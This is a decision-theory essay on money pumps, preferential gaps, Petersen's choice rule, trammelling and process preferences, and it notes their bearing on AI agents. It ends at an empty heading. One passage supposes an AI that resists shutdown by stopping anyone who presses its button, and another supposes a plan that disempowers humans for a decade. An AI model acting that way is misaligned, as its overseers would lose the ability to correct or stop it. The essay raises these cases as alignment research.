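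Agents with cyclic preferences cannot avoid exploitation as easily. To keep its apple without paying, the agent in the repaired fruit pump must refuse every offer, including the final offer of a quince, which it prefers to the apple. Philosophers call sticking to a plan like this resolute choice. Gustafsson considers it irrational when it goes against the agent's preference, for the same reason he thought the candidate should not refuse a trade she prefers. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs much less resolve, because it only has to follow its plan when its preferences don't settle the choice.

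### Gustafsson's stronger pump

Gustafsson calls this milder kind of resolve the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows the plan it adopted as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality does. By the second choice, the agent can no longer keep the egg without losing a dollar. Gustafsson treats the earlier chance to do so as a sunk cost and holds that only the options still open should matter. If so, taking the egg less a dollar at that point cannot be irrational.

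Yet the two choices together are irrational, since the agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. If the second choice was not irrational, the first must have been. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so going on was irrational even for an agent that then takes the album. A rational agent therefore keeps the egg, because going on could leave it worse off and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg.

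A cautious agent avoids losing in the two-step pump, but Gustafsson uses that caution to construct a pump that forces a loss. The agent starts with the egg, and a trader makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the egg.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| First | Egg less $1 | Accepts, because refusing could lead to the egg less $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1 |
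| Second | Egg less $2 | May accept or refuse, because refusing leads to the album |
| Third | Album | Accepts, because refusing could lead to the album less $1 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the album |
| Fourth | Album less $1 | May accept or refuse, because refusing leaves it with the egg |

The agent works out its choices from the bottom row up, then accepts the first offer, paying a dollar to keep an egg it could have kept for free. If the gap is equally robust however much money the agent has, Gustafsson can extend the scheme so that the first payment is ruinous. He holds that there is no rational luck, so on his view the mere possibility of such a case makes the gap irrational.

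Thornley's policy defeats this pump too, starting from the bottom row. An agent that has refused the album will not take the album less a dollar, so refusing the third offer now leads to the egg. Likewise, an agent that has refused the egg less a dollar will not take the egg less two. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the egg or the album. The agent prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar and does not consider the album worse, so the same caution that made it pay before now makes it refuse the first offer.

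The dispute is about whether an agent may give weight to options it no longer has. Gustafsson would say that an agent at the fourth offer has no good reason to insist on the egg. But by his own principles, choosing the egg isn't irrational, because the agent has no preference between the two options. Anyone who predicts that capable agents will lose money through gaps in their preferences has to show that they won't follow a policy of giving weight to past options. Gustafsson's argument doesn't show this and wasn't meant to, since it concerns what rationality requires.

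Bales wants to predict how AI systems behave, and he suspects that the completeness pump succeeds for that purpose. One consideration in his favour is that gaps are hard to see in behaviour. On his behavioural reading of preference, an agent that always keeps the album after giving up the egg appears to prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. The gap remains, however, because the same agent might choose either if it had never owned the egg. To detect the gap, an observer would need to see the agent make the choice after different histories.

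Even if we drop completeness, we can still model agents formally. Bales points to models of agents that violate both completeness and continuity, but he worries that these models constrain an agent so little that we may learn little from them about what it will do.

### Petersen's choice rule

Researchers disagree about whether a policy like Thornley's protects the agent. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, a claim that depends on whether the parts of an agent can make contracts with each other. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to prove them wrong about dominated strategies.

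An agent is unexploitable in Petersen's terms if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either. The coin-tossing owner of the egg is unexploitable, as far as the two-step pump goes, but not opportunistic. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is meant to secure both properties. At each point the agent does the following:

1. It discards every plan to which it strictly prefers another available plan.
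2. It discards any remaining plan that it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
3. From the plans that are left, it picks any that was not worse than some other plan it could have followed earlier.

In the egg case, the agent has three plans at the start: keep the egg, go on and take the album, or go on and take the egg less a dollar. It discards the last because it prefers to keep the egg. If it goes on, the album and the egg less a dollar both survive the first two steps. But taking the egg less a dollar was worse than keeping the egg, so the third step leaves only the album.

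The second step matters when preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers Rome to Oslo, considers Oslo and Bergen equally good, and has a preferential gap between Rome and Bergen. The agent first discards Oslo because it prefers Rome, and then discards Bergen because it considers Bergen as good as Oslo. Petersen's results allow such preferences because they require only strong acyclicity, which forbids any cycle where the agent ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next.

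Petersen proves results for several ways of planning ahead. In one, the agent knows what each choice will lead to, makes the plan that looks best at each step, and is free to reconsider. If it follows the rule, every plan it finds acceptable now will remain acceptable as it proceeds, and it will never later accept anything it would have ruled out earlier. It therefore never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have planned for. The same holds when chance affects the outcome, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

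Petersen can drop that proviso for an agent that reasons backwards. Ordinary backward induction gives no answer when two later options are tied or unranked, so this agent works out what it would do if it took each of them, then compares the results. It avoids dominated plans even when someone predicts its later choices and sets the odds accordingly. But Petersen also shows that this agent needs the third step of the rule as well as the first two. The third step takes account of what the agent could have done earlier, which Gustafsson thinks a rational agent should ignore.

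These results are limited to finite decision problems in which the agent's preferences stay the same and its probabilities are precise. An agent that does not know about some branch of the problem may miss a better option, but so may an agent with complete preferences. The rule also requires the agent to remember plans it can no longer follow. Most importantly, Petersen shows that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies if they follow the rule, but does not estimate how likely an AI system is to follow it. The theorem does not settle whether the rule would narrow the agent's choices until its gaps made no practical difference. Researchers have begun training agents to have gaps, but this does not show that the agents keep them.

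### What the other axioms lose

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness, so it has no utility function of the kind in the theorem. Gustafsson also assumes completeness in his money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, transitivity, independence and continuity.

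Gustafsson's argument for transitivity relies on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. If it also prefers C to A, its preferences are cyclic, and the repaired fruit pump works on it. If it is indifferent between A and C, Gustafsson takes a small amount away from A. The agent still prefers the reduced A to B, but it now prefers C to the reduced A, which creates a cycle. If it has a gap between A and C, this method fails because the gap can remain after the small loss. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule out that case.

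An exploiter can take money from this agent if it doesn't know which offers are coming. The exploiter first lets it choose between A and C. If it takes C, the exploiter sells it B for a cent and then A for another cent, so it ends up with A but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. If the agent knows about the later offers, it foresees this loss and chooses A at the start.

One of Thornley's critics found it odd that the agent pays to avoid having further options. If A costs a cent at the start, the agent will pay the cent to avoid losing two. But in a simple choice between A and C, without charges or later offers, it will sometimes take C. Thornley agreed that this looks weird and was inclined to call it irrational. But he denied that the agent follows a dominated strategy, since it never settles for anything when it could have had something it strictly prefers.

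One of Gustafsson's arguments in this area works without completeness, and its conclusion is strong acyclicity, the condition that Petersen's results require. Money pumps give an agent reason to remove every cycle that contains a strict preference. Once it has done so, Petersen's rule lets it avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences. As Petersen notes, the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that strongly acyclic preferences are exactly those that can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. The agent could therefore fill its gaps without giving up any preference it already has, but the threat of a sure loss does not oblige it to.

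### The dispute over coherence theorems

When Thornley says that there are no coherence theorems, he means theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

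The best candidate is Abraham Wald's Complete Class Theorem, which concerns policies that specify what an agent will do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every possible set of circumstances and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to those circumstances. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

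The proof requires complete preferences because it starts by giving each policy a score in each set of circumstances. These scores make each policy a list of numbers, or a point in space. If a policy is undominated, a flat surface separates the available points from all the points that would dominate it, and the slope of that surface gives the probabilities. If an agent's preferences have gaps, no single number expresses how good an outcome is, so there are no points to separate.

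One critic replied that a money pump could supply the missing assumption, and that adding it to the Complete Class Theorem would give a coherence theorem. The critic argued that when an agent lacks a preference between two things, a trader can swap them in whichever direction suits him, because the agent has no reason to object. But an agent can have reason to object if it has already turned down something better than what the trader is now offering. The money pump works only on an agent that chooses at random when it lacks a preference.

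The same critic asked for a concrete example of something powerful that is neither coherent nor dominated, and compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock. The egg owner who refuses to buy the egg back is a small example. Petersen's results cover agents with any finite number of preference gaps and choices. Neither describes a working AI system, so the request for a powerful example still has some merit.

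Another critic produced a theorem about prices around loops like those in the previous section. If no loop has a positive total price, an agent that would pay to move from possible world A to B, and from B to C, will move from C back to A only if someone pays it. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since it puts a price on every move. He thought that people who summarise a theorem in English may leave out some of its assumptions, and that others had already made Thornley's main point in different words. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

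Even with complete preferences over outcomes, an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game with a hidden whole number. The player can refuse to play and get nothing, or choose a number by counting up to it. The player dies if they choose the hidden number and gets a cookie if they choose any other. They prefer a cookie to nothing and nothing to death.

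Refusing is undominated, because whatever number the player chooses could be the hidden one. But no expected utility maximiser would refuse. Suppose death is a million times as bad as the cookie is good. There are infinitely many numbers, so however the player spreads its probabilities, some number has less than one chance in two million of being the hidden one, and choosing that number has positive expected utility. The same reasoning works for any finite ratio. A player who always refuses will not accept even the smallest risk of death for a cookie, which violates continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson has no true money pump. The post reports that undominated strategies maximise expected utility in single-turn games, but leaves open whether they do in games with a fixed maximum length.

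Another objection to Thornley is that an agent with a single gap hardly differs from an expected utility maximiser. He agrees, but replies that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many may behave quite differently. He also grants that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, could well end up with something close to a maximiser. He mainly disputes the claim that the threat of exploitation will lead a powerful agent that starts with gaps to lose them later.

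## Whether avoiding losses completes an agent's preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by refusing every swap it does not strictly prefer, even if it doesn't remember what it has turned down. An egg owner who did this would never take the album, and so could not lose by buying the egg back. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that many real systems, including financial markets, behave this way and have no utility function. Four years later he had changed his mind. Refusing so many swaps is safe but wasteful, and he now thought a system would stop the waste by completing its preferences.

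### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It prefers both toppings to either alone, and either alone to plain cheese. It has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

An agent with incomplete preferences can be modeled as a committee of two subagents. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes the pizza only if neither objects. The committee is safe from money pumps because every swap it accepts benefits at least one subagent and harms neither, so no series of swaps can bring it back to its first pizza with less money.

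Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that have no cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. Each subagent gives every option a number, and the committee prefers B to A exactly when every subagent gives B the higher number. An agent with a utility function needs only one subagent, and the pizza agent needs two. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices that involve risk.

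A market is a committee of traders. Suppose Ana values a pepper as much as two mushrooms, Ben values a mushroom as much as two peppers, and the market contains 100 of each. If Ana owns everything, she will refuse to give an outsider a pepper for a mushroom, whereas Ben would agree if he owned everything. An outsider who sees only the totals cannot predict whether the market will make the trade, because that depends on who grew rich in earlier trades. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent.

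We could include ownership in the description of the outcome, so that "Ana owns everything" and "Ben owns everything" are different states. But then the market has a preferential gap between them. Neither person will give their wealth to the other, so the market stays in whichever state it is in.

### Sure losses and forgone gains

Caution like the committee's can make an agent miss out on gains. The professor wanted $5 to swap posts in either direction, so she would refuse if one university offered her $4 to move from her full professorship to an associate one, and refuse again if another later offered her $4 to move back. If she had accepted both offers, she would have the same post and $8 more.

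The professor's strategy was dominated, but nobody exploited her, since she still has everything she started with. The threat of exploitation gives an agent reason to avoid loops whose prices add up to more than zero, where it takes a sure loss, but not loops like hers, where the prices add up to less than zero and it misses a sure gain. An agent with a utility function has neither kind of loop.

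The two kinds of loop also differ in who has a motive to arrange them. The dean had a motive to lead the candidate round her cycle, because he kept her $60. Anyone who led the professor round hers would lose $8, so an adversary looking for weaknesses in an agent's preferences will never present it with a loop like the professor's. The agent will come across one only when different parties happen to want the swaps for their own reasons. Wentworth originally relied on a similar contrast, arguing that evolution and market competition select against systems that waste resources, but usually not against systems just because their choices depend on their history.

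### Completing preferences by contract

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded Wentworth that this conclusion was premature, because traders who keep missing gains have a reason to make a deal. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate the argument with a pizza they have to share. They start with plain cheese, which both value at 0, and receive three random offers to replace whatever they have. Either can veto a change.

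John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings, and they use a lottery, explained below, to make the contract fair.

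| Final topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

Under the contract, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability two-thirds. They draw lots once, when they sign. The only effect is to move 3/64 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so each of them gains 3/64 of a unit. If David gave up his veto for certain, John would gain 7/64 and David only 1/64, because they would get anchovy less often. With other odds David could lose from such a deal, so the contract needs the lottery.

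The argument generalises to any system that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This pattern is a preferential gap, with the egg as B, the egg less a dollar as A and the album as C. Making the system prefer C to A with some probability increases its chance of ending up with C, and making it prefer B to C with some probability reduces that chance. Some pair of probabilities therefore leaves the chance of C unchanged and moves probability from A to B. Wentworth and Lorell show that if a system has no such pattern, its preferences already fit a utility function. They conclude that only complete or effectively complete preferences are stable once a system can make commitments.

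Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they did, they might accept mushroom because a vegetarian was likely to swap a sausage pizza for it, and the value of each topping would then change over time. John and David also have to agree about the odds. If David expects many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John does, there may be no lottery that both accept, although people who disagree about odds can also bet with each other.

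If the argument is right, a broker could profit from incomplete preferences by designing the contract and charging a share of the gains. Unlike a money pump, this would make the traders better off, and they could decline without losing anything they have. Wentworth and Lorell ask economists, most of whom hold that real markets generally have no representative agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" One possible answer is that such contracts are hard to design and sell.

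### Choosing among whole plans

A simpler case shows what the contract achieves. Two subagents know that one of two equally likely offers will arrive. One offer is worth +3 to the first subagent and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. Whichever offer arrives, the subagent that would lose from it vetoes it. Here is what each plan is worth to them on average before they know which offer will arrive.

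| Plan | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only (+3, −1) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only (−1, +3) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept both offers | +1 | +1 |

Both subagents would gain by committing in advance to accept whichever offer comes. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would also accept either offer, since each adds 2 to the sum. So it seems that the committee must become a maximiser to get the gain.

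Thornley replies that the committee misses the gain only because it uses a short-sighted veto rule, judging each offer as it arrives. An agent could instead compare whole plans, discard any plan if another is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one, and choose freely among the rest. Here it discards only the plan of refusing both offers. It may then decide to accept both, and when (+3, −1) arrives, accepting does not go against its preferences, because it has no preference between that offer and nothing.

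Taking the gain does not require a new preference. If the agent had met (+3, −1) with no chance of the other offer, it could have refused, whereas an agent that maximised the sum would have had to accept. Many different utility functions also lead to the gain. A maximiser that gives the first subagent a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w accepts (+3, −1) if w is more than ¼, and (−1, +3) if w is less than ¾. It therefore accepts both offers at any weight between ¼ and ¾, and there is no weight at which it refuses both.

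The reply works better for a single agent than for a real committee. When (+3, −1) arrives, the second subagent is about to lose 1 and would like its veto back, so traders in a market need an enforceable contract. A single agent with gaps in its preferences only has to keep to its plan when it has no preference for abandoning it. We can describe such an agent as a committee even if it contains no parties that bargain with each other.

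The example also assumes that an agent prefers a gamble whenever all its subagents expect to gain from it. Someone might deny this, because whichever offer arrives, the agent gets something that it does not prefer to nothing. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, an agent may refuse to rank one gamble below another if the first is guaranteed not to give it a final outcome it likes less than the second's. The agent may then refuse both offers. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against the principle using a different kind of case, in which a coin toss has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. That box gives the same chances of the egg and the album as the other, plus a dollar, and they argue that a rational agent must prefer it. Their argument doesn't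 settle the case of the two offers, because neither offer is better than nothing. We could avoid the question if both offers were certain to arrive, one after the other, since accepting both would leave each subagent with +2.

Thornley also doubts that missed gains would lead an agent to change its preferences. If the agent looks ahead, it can plan to take the gain and needs no contract. If it doesn't, it won't know that it missed anything. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer or training process could look ahead for a short-sighted agent and complete its preferences. Thornley accepts that this could happen. But this is different from the claim that a capable agent will complete its own preferences to avoid dominated strategies, and a designer who wanted gaps in the agent's preferences could choose to keep them.

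Even a designer does not always gain by completing an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent will have to choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, choosing the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar. The other half, choosing the egg would lead to an offer of the album plus a dollar. If the agent chooses the egg with probability p, it misses a sure improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Giving the agent a preference for the egg or the album changes p but not the chance of missing an improvement. Wentworth pointed out that in Thornley's examples the agent loses nothing by completing its preferences either. He suspected that the examples work only because they are small, and that in a world with many possible trades, completing one's preferences would usually bring some gain.

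### Trammelling

An agent that chooses among whole plans can still behave more and more like a maximiser. Each time it gives something up, it rules out everything worse than what it gave up. One of Thornley's critics suggested that the agent is completing its preferences lazily, one decision at a time. Thornley agreed that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen.

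Petersen calls this narrowing of an agent's acceptable options "trammelling". *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains several results about when it occurs in agents that follow Petersen's choice rule. Petersen adapted the rule from one for single choices, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

| What the agent knows about later choices | Does trammelling occur? | Support |
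|---|---|---|
| It knows them, or has probabilities for them | No | Conceptual argument |
| Some come as a surprise but offer no new outcomes | No | Proof |
| Some come as a surprise and offer new outcomes | Sometimes, within a limit | Proof |

In the conceptual argument, Petersen and Eric Chen distinguish between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent does. Their example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but its preferences did not require it to choose the hay over the water. Petersen and Chen argue that the later choices of an agent with a plan are predictable in the same way, because the agent is carrying out a plan that it picked freely.

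Surprises are different because the agent could not have planned for them. Suppose an agent chooses the album over the egg, and a stranger unexpectedly offers it the egg less a dollar for the album. Its preferences alone would permit the swap, but it can't accept because it already turned down the egg without the dollar loss.

To limit how far this can go, Petersen sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. Suppose jobs in accountancy, music and farming form three such classes. The agent prefers no other job to the best one in each class, so its past choices can't rule that job out. However many choices it faces, it will always have at least three jobs to choose freely among.

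This guarantee protects only the best outcome in each class, and the agent may rarely get to choose among those. It also requires outcomes to divide neatly into classes, which they often do not. For example, David and John can compare plain cheese with both mushroom and anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy, so the three toppings do not fit into any set of classes. The same problem arises if a million dollars would make the agent prefer the egg to the album. Petersen's other main caveats are that the first row of the table rests on an argument some readers may reject, and that the proofs about surprises do not cover chance events.

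### Whether a narrowed agent still has a gap

Wentworth objected that Petersen had removed the problem only by definition. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start, which is when all the trammelling happens, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. He argued that the possibility that it might have picked a different plan gives little reassurance about what it will do. For example, an agent might have a preferential gap between having its shutdown button pressed and not having it pressed. When someone switches it on, it might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop anyone who tries.

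Petersen agreed that permitting several plans is not enough to prevent this, and said that Thornley's proposal for shutdown adds further requirements. But Petersen denied that the agent's choice reveals a complete set of preferences. Offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album, the agent might take the album the first time and the egg plus a dollar the second. An observer who inferred from the first choice that it preferred the album would predict the second choice incorrectly.

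We can sometimes tell from a single series of choices that an agent avoids losses without having complete preferences. Suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps the album back for the egg, and then refuses to give up the egg for the album plus a dollar. A maximiser would make the first two swaps only if it were indifferent between the egg and the album, and then it would accept the album plus a dollar. An agent that compares whole plans can make all three choices, because it never ends up with anything worse than it could have had.

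The case is harder when an agent that once turned down the egg reliably keeps the album for that reason and refuses the egg less a dollar. Thornley suggests that this is not yet a preference, because someone who prefers the album would also pay a little to increase their chance of getting it, and this agent might not. A critic replied with a pump that uses lotteries. The trader offers a choice between a 90% and a 10% chance of the album, with the egg less a dollar as the other prize. An agent that does not care about the odds may take the 10% chance, and will then probably get the egg less a dollar, which is worse than the egg it turned down. This loss is not guaranteed, so the pump is not exploitation in the strict sense. But to avoid the risk, an agent would have to care about the odds, and would then act much as if it preferred the album to the egg less a dollar.

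Whether the gap still matters therefore depends on what we want to predict. If an agent has settled on one plan for every choice it will ever face, the gap makes no difference to its later behaviour, and Wentworth's description of it as a maximiser is accurate. The gap does matter if the agent has not yet settled on a plan, if it meets a choice it had not planned for, or if many copies of it start from the same position and go different ways. Petersen and Wentworth eventually agreed that the question is whether an agent that follows the rule in a rich environment would show gaps in its behaviour, but they did not agree on the answer.

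Thornley concedes that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers the egg to the album will resist a change that reverses its preference, because it would then choose the album. An agent with a gap between the two has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference, because it finds either choice acceptable.

### What the escape costs

A maximiser can decide whether to accept a swap by comparing two numbers. An agent with gaps that chooses at random when it lacks a preference has to remember what it has turned down to avoid losses. If its preferences are transitive, it can forget any refused option that is worse than another refused option, because the better one rules out everything that the worse one does. For example, an agent that has turned down 1,000 jobs in accountancy and music, and can rank the jobs within each field, needs to remember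 only the best job in each. It has to remember more when there are many options it cannot compare. If the agent loses its memory, or hands its work to a copy that lacks it, a trader can sell it the egg less a dollar.

The veto rule also avoids sure losses, and it needs no memory, so an agent concerned only with exploitation could use it alone. Comparing whole plans takes more computation. An agent that expects twenty offers and can accept or refuse each has more than a million plans to consider, though it may be able to discard many of them together.

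The agent may also not know what offers are coming. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza, can swap it for anchovy, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. One critic argued that it must take the anchovy. If the pepperoni turns up, the agent will have something better than mushroom, and if not, it will have something that is no worse. The underlying principle is that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Thornley replied that for an agent with gaps, this principle produces a cycle. We can see this by applying it four times to the toss of a coin:

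1. The album is better than a gamble that gives the album less a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails.
2. That gamble is better than the egg.
3. The egg is better than a gamble that gives the egg less a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
4. That gamble is better than the album.

The agent would have avoided one way of missing gains by acquiring preferences that a trader can exploit. Thornley therefore thinks the agent may keep the mushroom. Similarly, an accountant may reasonably turn down a career in music even if it has a small chance of leading back to accountancy at a salary one dollar higher.

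Wentworth regarded ignorance of future offers as the main problem with Thornley's approach, since real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. But complete preferences do not remove the need for foresight. If an agent that never looks ahead has a strict ranking with pepperoni above mushroom and anchovy at the top or in the middle, it will swap mushroom for anchovy, and so will not be left with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. If anchovy is at the bottom, the agent will refuse the swap and miss the pepperoni, as the committee did. Complete preferences therefore save a short-sighted agent from this loss only if whoever completed them had a good idea of which offers would come.

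## Preferences about how an outcome comes about

In each money pump so far, the loss showed in what the agent held at the end. The candidate, for example, had her old contract back and $60 less. But an agent may also care about what happens on the way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a restaurant customer borrowed from Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, a cent to swap that for a mushroom one, and a cent to get the onion pizza back. If he cares about which pizza he eats, he has wasted three cents. But if he has no interest in pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen and back, he has paid a cent each for three runs he enjoyed.

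Both customers make the same trades at the same prices, so you can't tell from the trades alone whether the restaurant has pumped anyone. Byrnes concludes that Yudkowsky's argument relies on an assumption about what the customer's preferences are about. He distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. Preferences about future states depend only on how the world is after a course of action is over, usually long after. The others can depend on anything, including what happens during the course of action, so they include process preferences, which are about how an outcome comes about.

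The distinction interests Byrnes because some of what people want from AI systems seems to concern how an outcome comes about. For example, he would like an AI system to prefer plans in which humans remain in control. A plan that disempowers everyone for ten years and then hands power back goes against that preference, even though it satisfies the future-state preference that humans end up in control. If exploitation pushed capable agents to care only about future states, it would push them away from preferring that humans remain in control throughout.

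### Who chooses, and how

Economists have long studied such preferences. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that someone who is maximising may care about the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to walk over and take it. She looks inconsistent if we list only chairs as outcomes, because she sometimes turns down the chair she likes best. But once outcomes include how she came to sit there, she has an ordinary ranking: the best chair at the host's insistence, then a plain chair, then the best chair if she has to take it herself.

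Sen's other reason is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The owner of the egg had to take something even though her preferences did not rank the egg and the album.

The process may also involve chance. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. No utility function over the outcomes "the first child has it" and "the second child has it" fits this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of two equal numbers and cannot be higher than either.

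Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss an earlier case of the same kind from the economist Peter Diamond. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good. If giving a child a chance p of the treat is worth √p, for example, a fair coin toss gives each child a chance worth about 0.71. The total is about 1.41, whereas giving the treat to one of them outright is worth only 1. Someone who values chances this way wants to spread them evenly, much as one might want to spread income evenly.

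### One toss or many

Suppose each toss costs the mother a cent. She pays, and the first child wins. She can now give that child the treat or toss again. This looks like the choice she had before, when she preferred to toss. If she considers only what can still happen, she will keep paying to toss again. After a hundred tosses, she will be a dollar poorer and will still not have given either child the treat.

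Foresight would save her most of the money. If she knows she will have exactly ten opportunities to toss, she can see that she will take the last one whatever the earlier tosses show. The first nine tosses would therefore be pointless, and she would pay only for the tenth. But foresight would not protect her in this way if the opportunities never ran out, because no toss would be the last.

She has a better reason to stop: she remembers the first toss and knows that the losing child had an even chance. "The first child has the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the first child has the treat because I said so", and she wanted the toss because it leads to a fair outcome. She already has one, so a second toss would add nothing.

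A second toss could even make the first unfair. Suppose the second child loses and asks for another toss, and the mother would not have allowed the first child one. Before the first toss, the second child has a ½ chance of winning it and a ¼ chance of losing it but winning the second, so its total chance is ¾. A mother who wanted to give her children equal chances should refuse the second toss.

According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina objected that money pumps against people like the mother assume what they are meant to prove, because they rely on consequentialism. In decision theory, unlike in ethics, this word means the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. The independence axiom rests on the idea that we can evaluate each branch of a gamble without looking at the others, and consequentialism extends that idea to choices made over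 time. The mother already rejects the idea behind both, because what she thinks of one child's winning depends on whether the other could have won.

Bradley and Stefánsson identify a second assumption, Reduction, which requires an agent to rank a plan exactly as it would rank a single gamble with the same final results. They argue that someone who values chances for their own sake can reasonably depart from both assumptions and need not abandon her plans. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) similarly argues that if an agent values a prospect in its own right, and not only for what it may lead to, we cannot show that the agent is irrational by pointing to what it does over a series of choices.

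But valuing chances does not by itself stop the mother from tossing again. Once the first child has won, the children's chances are 1 and 0, worth a total of 1 on the √p scale. Another toss would bring the total back up to 1.41. She stops only if she still counts the chance the second child had before the toss, so she has to care about the past and remember it. If she forgot the first toss, or left the treat with an aunt who shared her values but had not seen the coin, she or the aunt would pay for another. The agent with preferential gaps depended on memory in the same way.

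### Why histories do not form loops

A money pump, as Gustafsson describes it, has to return the agent to where it started. An agent that cares about everything that has happened can never return there, because each trade adds to its history. At the end of the evening, the customer has an onion pizza after three runs to the kitchen, and no further trade can undo those runs.

Adding up the prices around a loop makes this precise. Suppose the customer will pay at most one cent for each swap.

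| Step | Price | Utilities if only the pizza matters | Utilities if the runs matter too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Onion = 0 | Onion after no runs = 0 |
| First swap | 1¢ | Pineapple = 1 | Pineapple after one run = 1 |
| Second swap | 1¢ | Mushroom = 2 | Mushroom after two runs = 2 |
| Third swap | 1¢ | Onion = 3, which contradicts the first row | Onion after three runs = 3 |

If only the pizza matters, the onion pizza would need two different utilities, so no utility function fits. If the runs matter too, the first and last rows describe different outcomes, which can have different utilities, so a utility function fits. This holds however many swaps he makes. Histories branch like a tree, so only one path leads from the start to any given history, and adding up the prices along that path gives a single utility for that history.

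So if an agent's preferences can concern its whole history, its payments along the way cannot prove it incoherent. But its preferences about histories can still be incoherent. Suppose the customer would always pay one more cent for one more run, yet prefers an evening with no runs and no charge to one with three runs and a three-cent charge. If he doesn't look ahead, he will buy three runs one at a time. He never returns to his starting point, but he ends up with an evening he likes less than one in which he bought nothing. To know that he has lost, we have to know how he ranks whole evenings, which we can't infer from his three payments.

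### Selling a process

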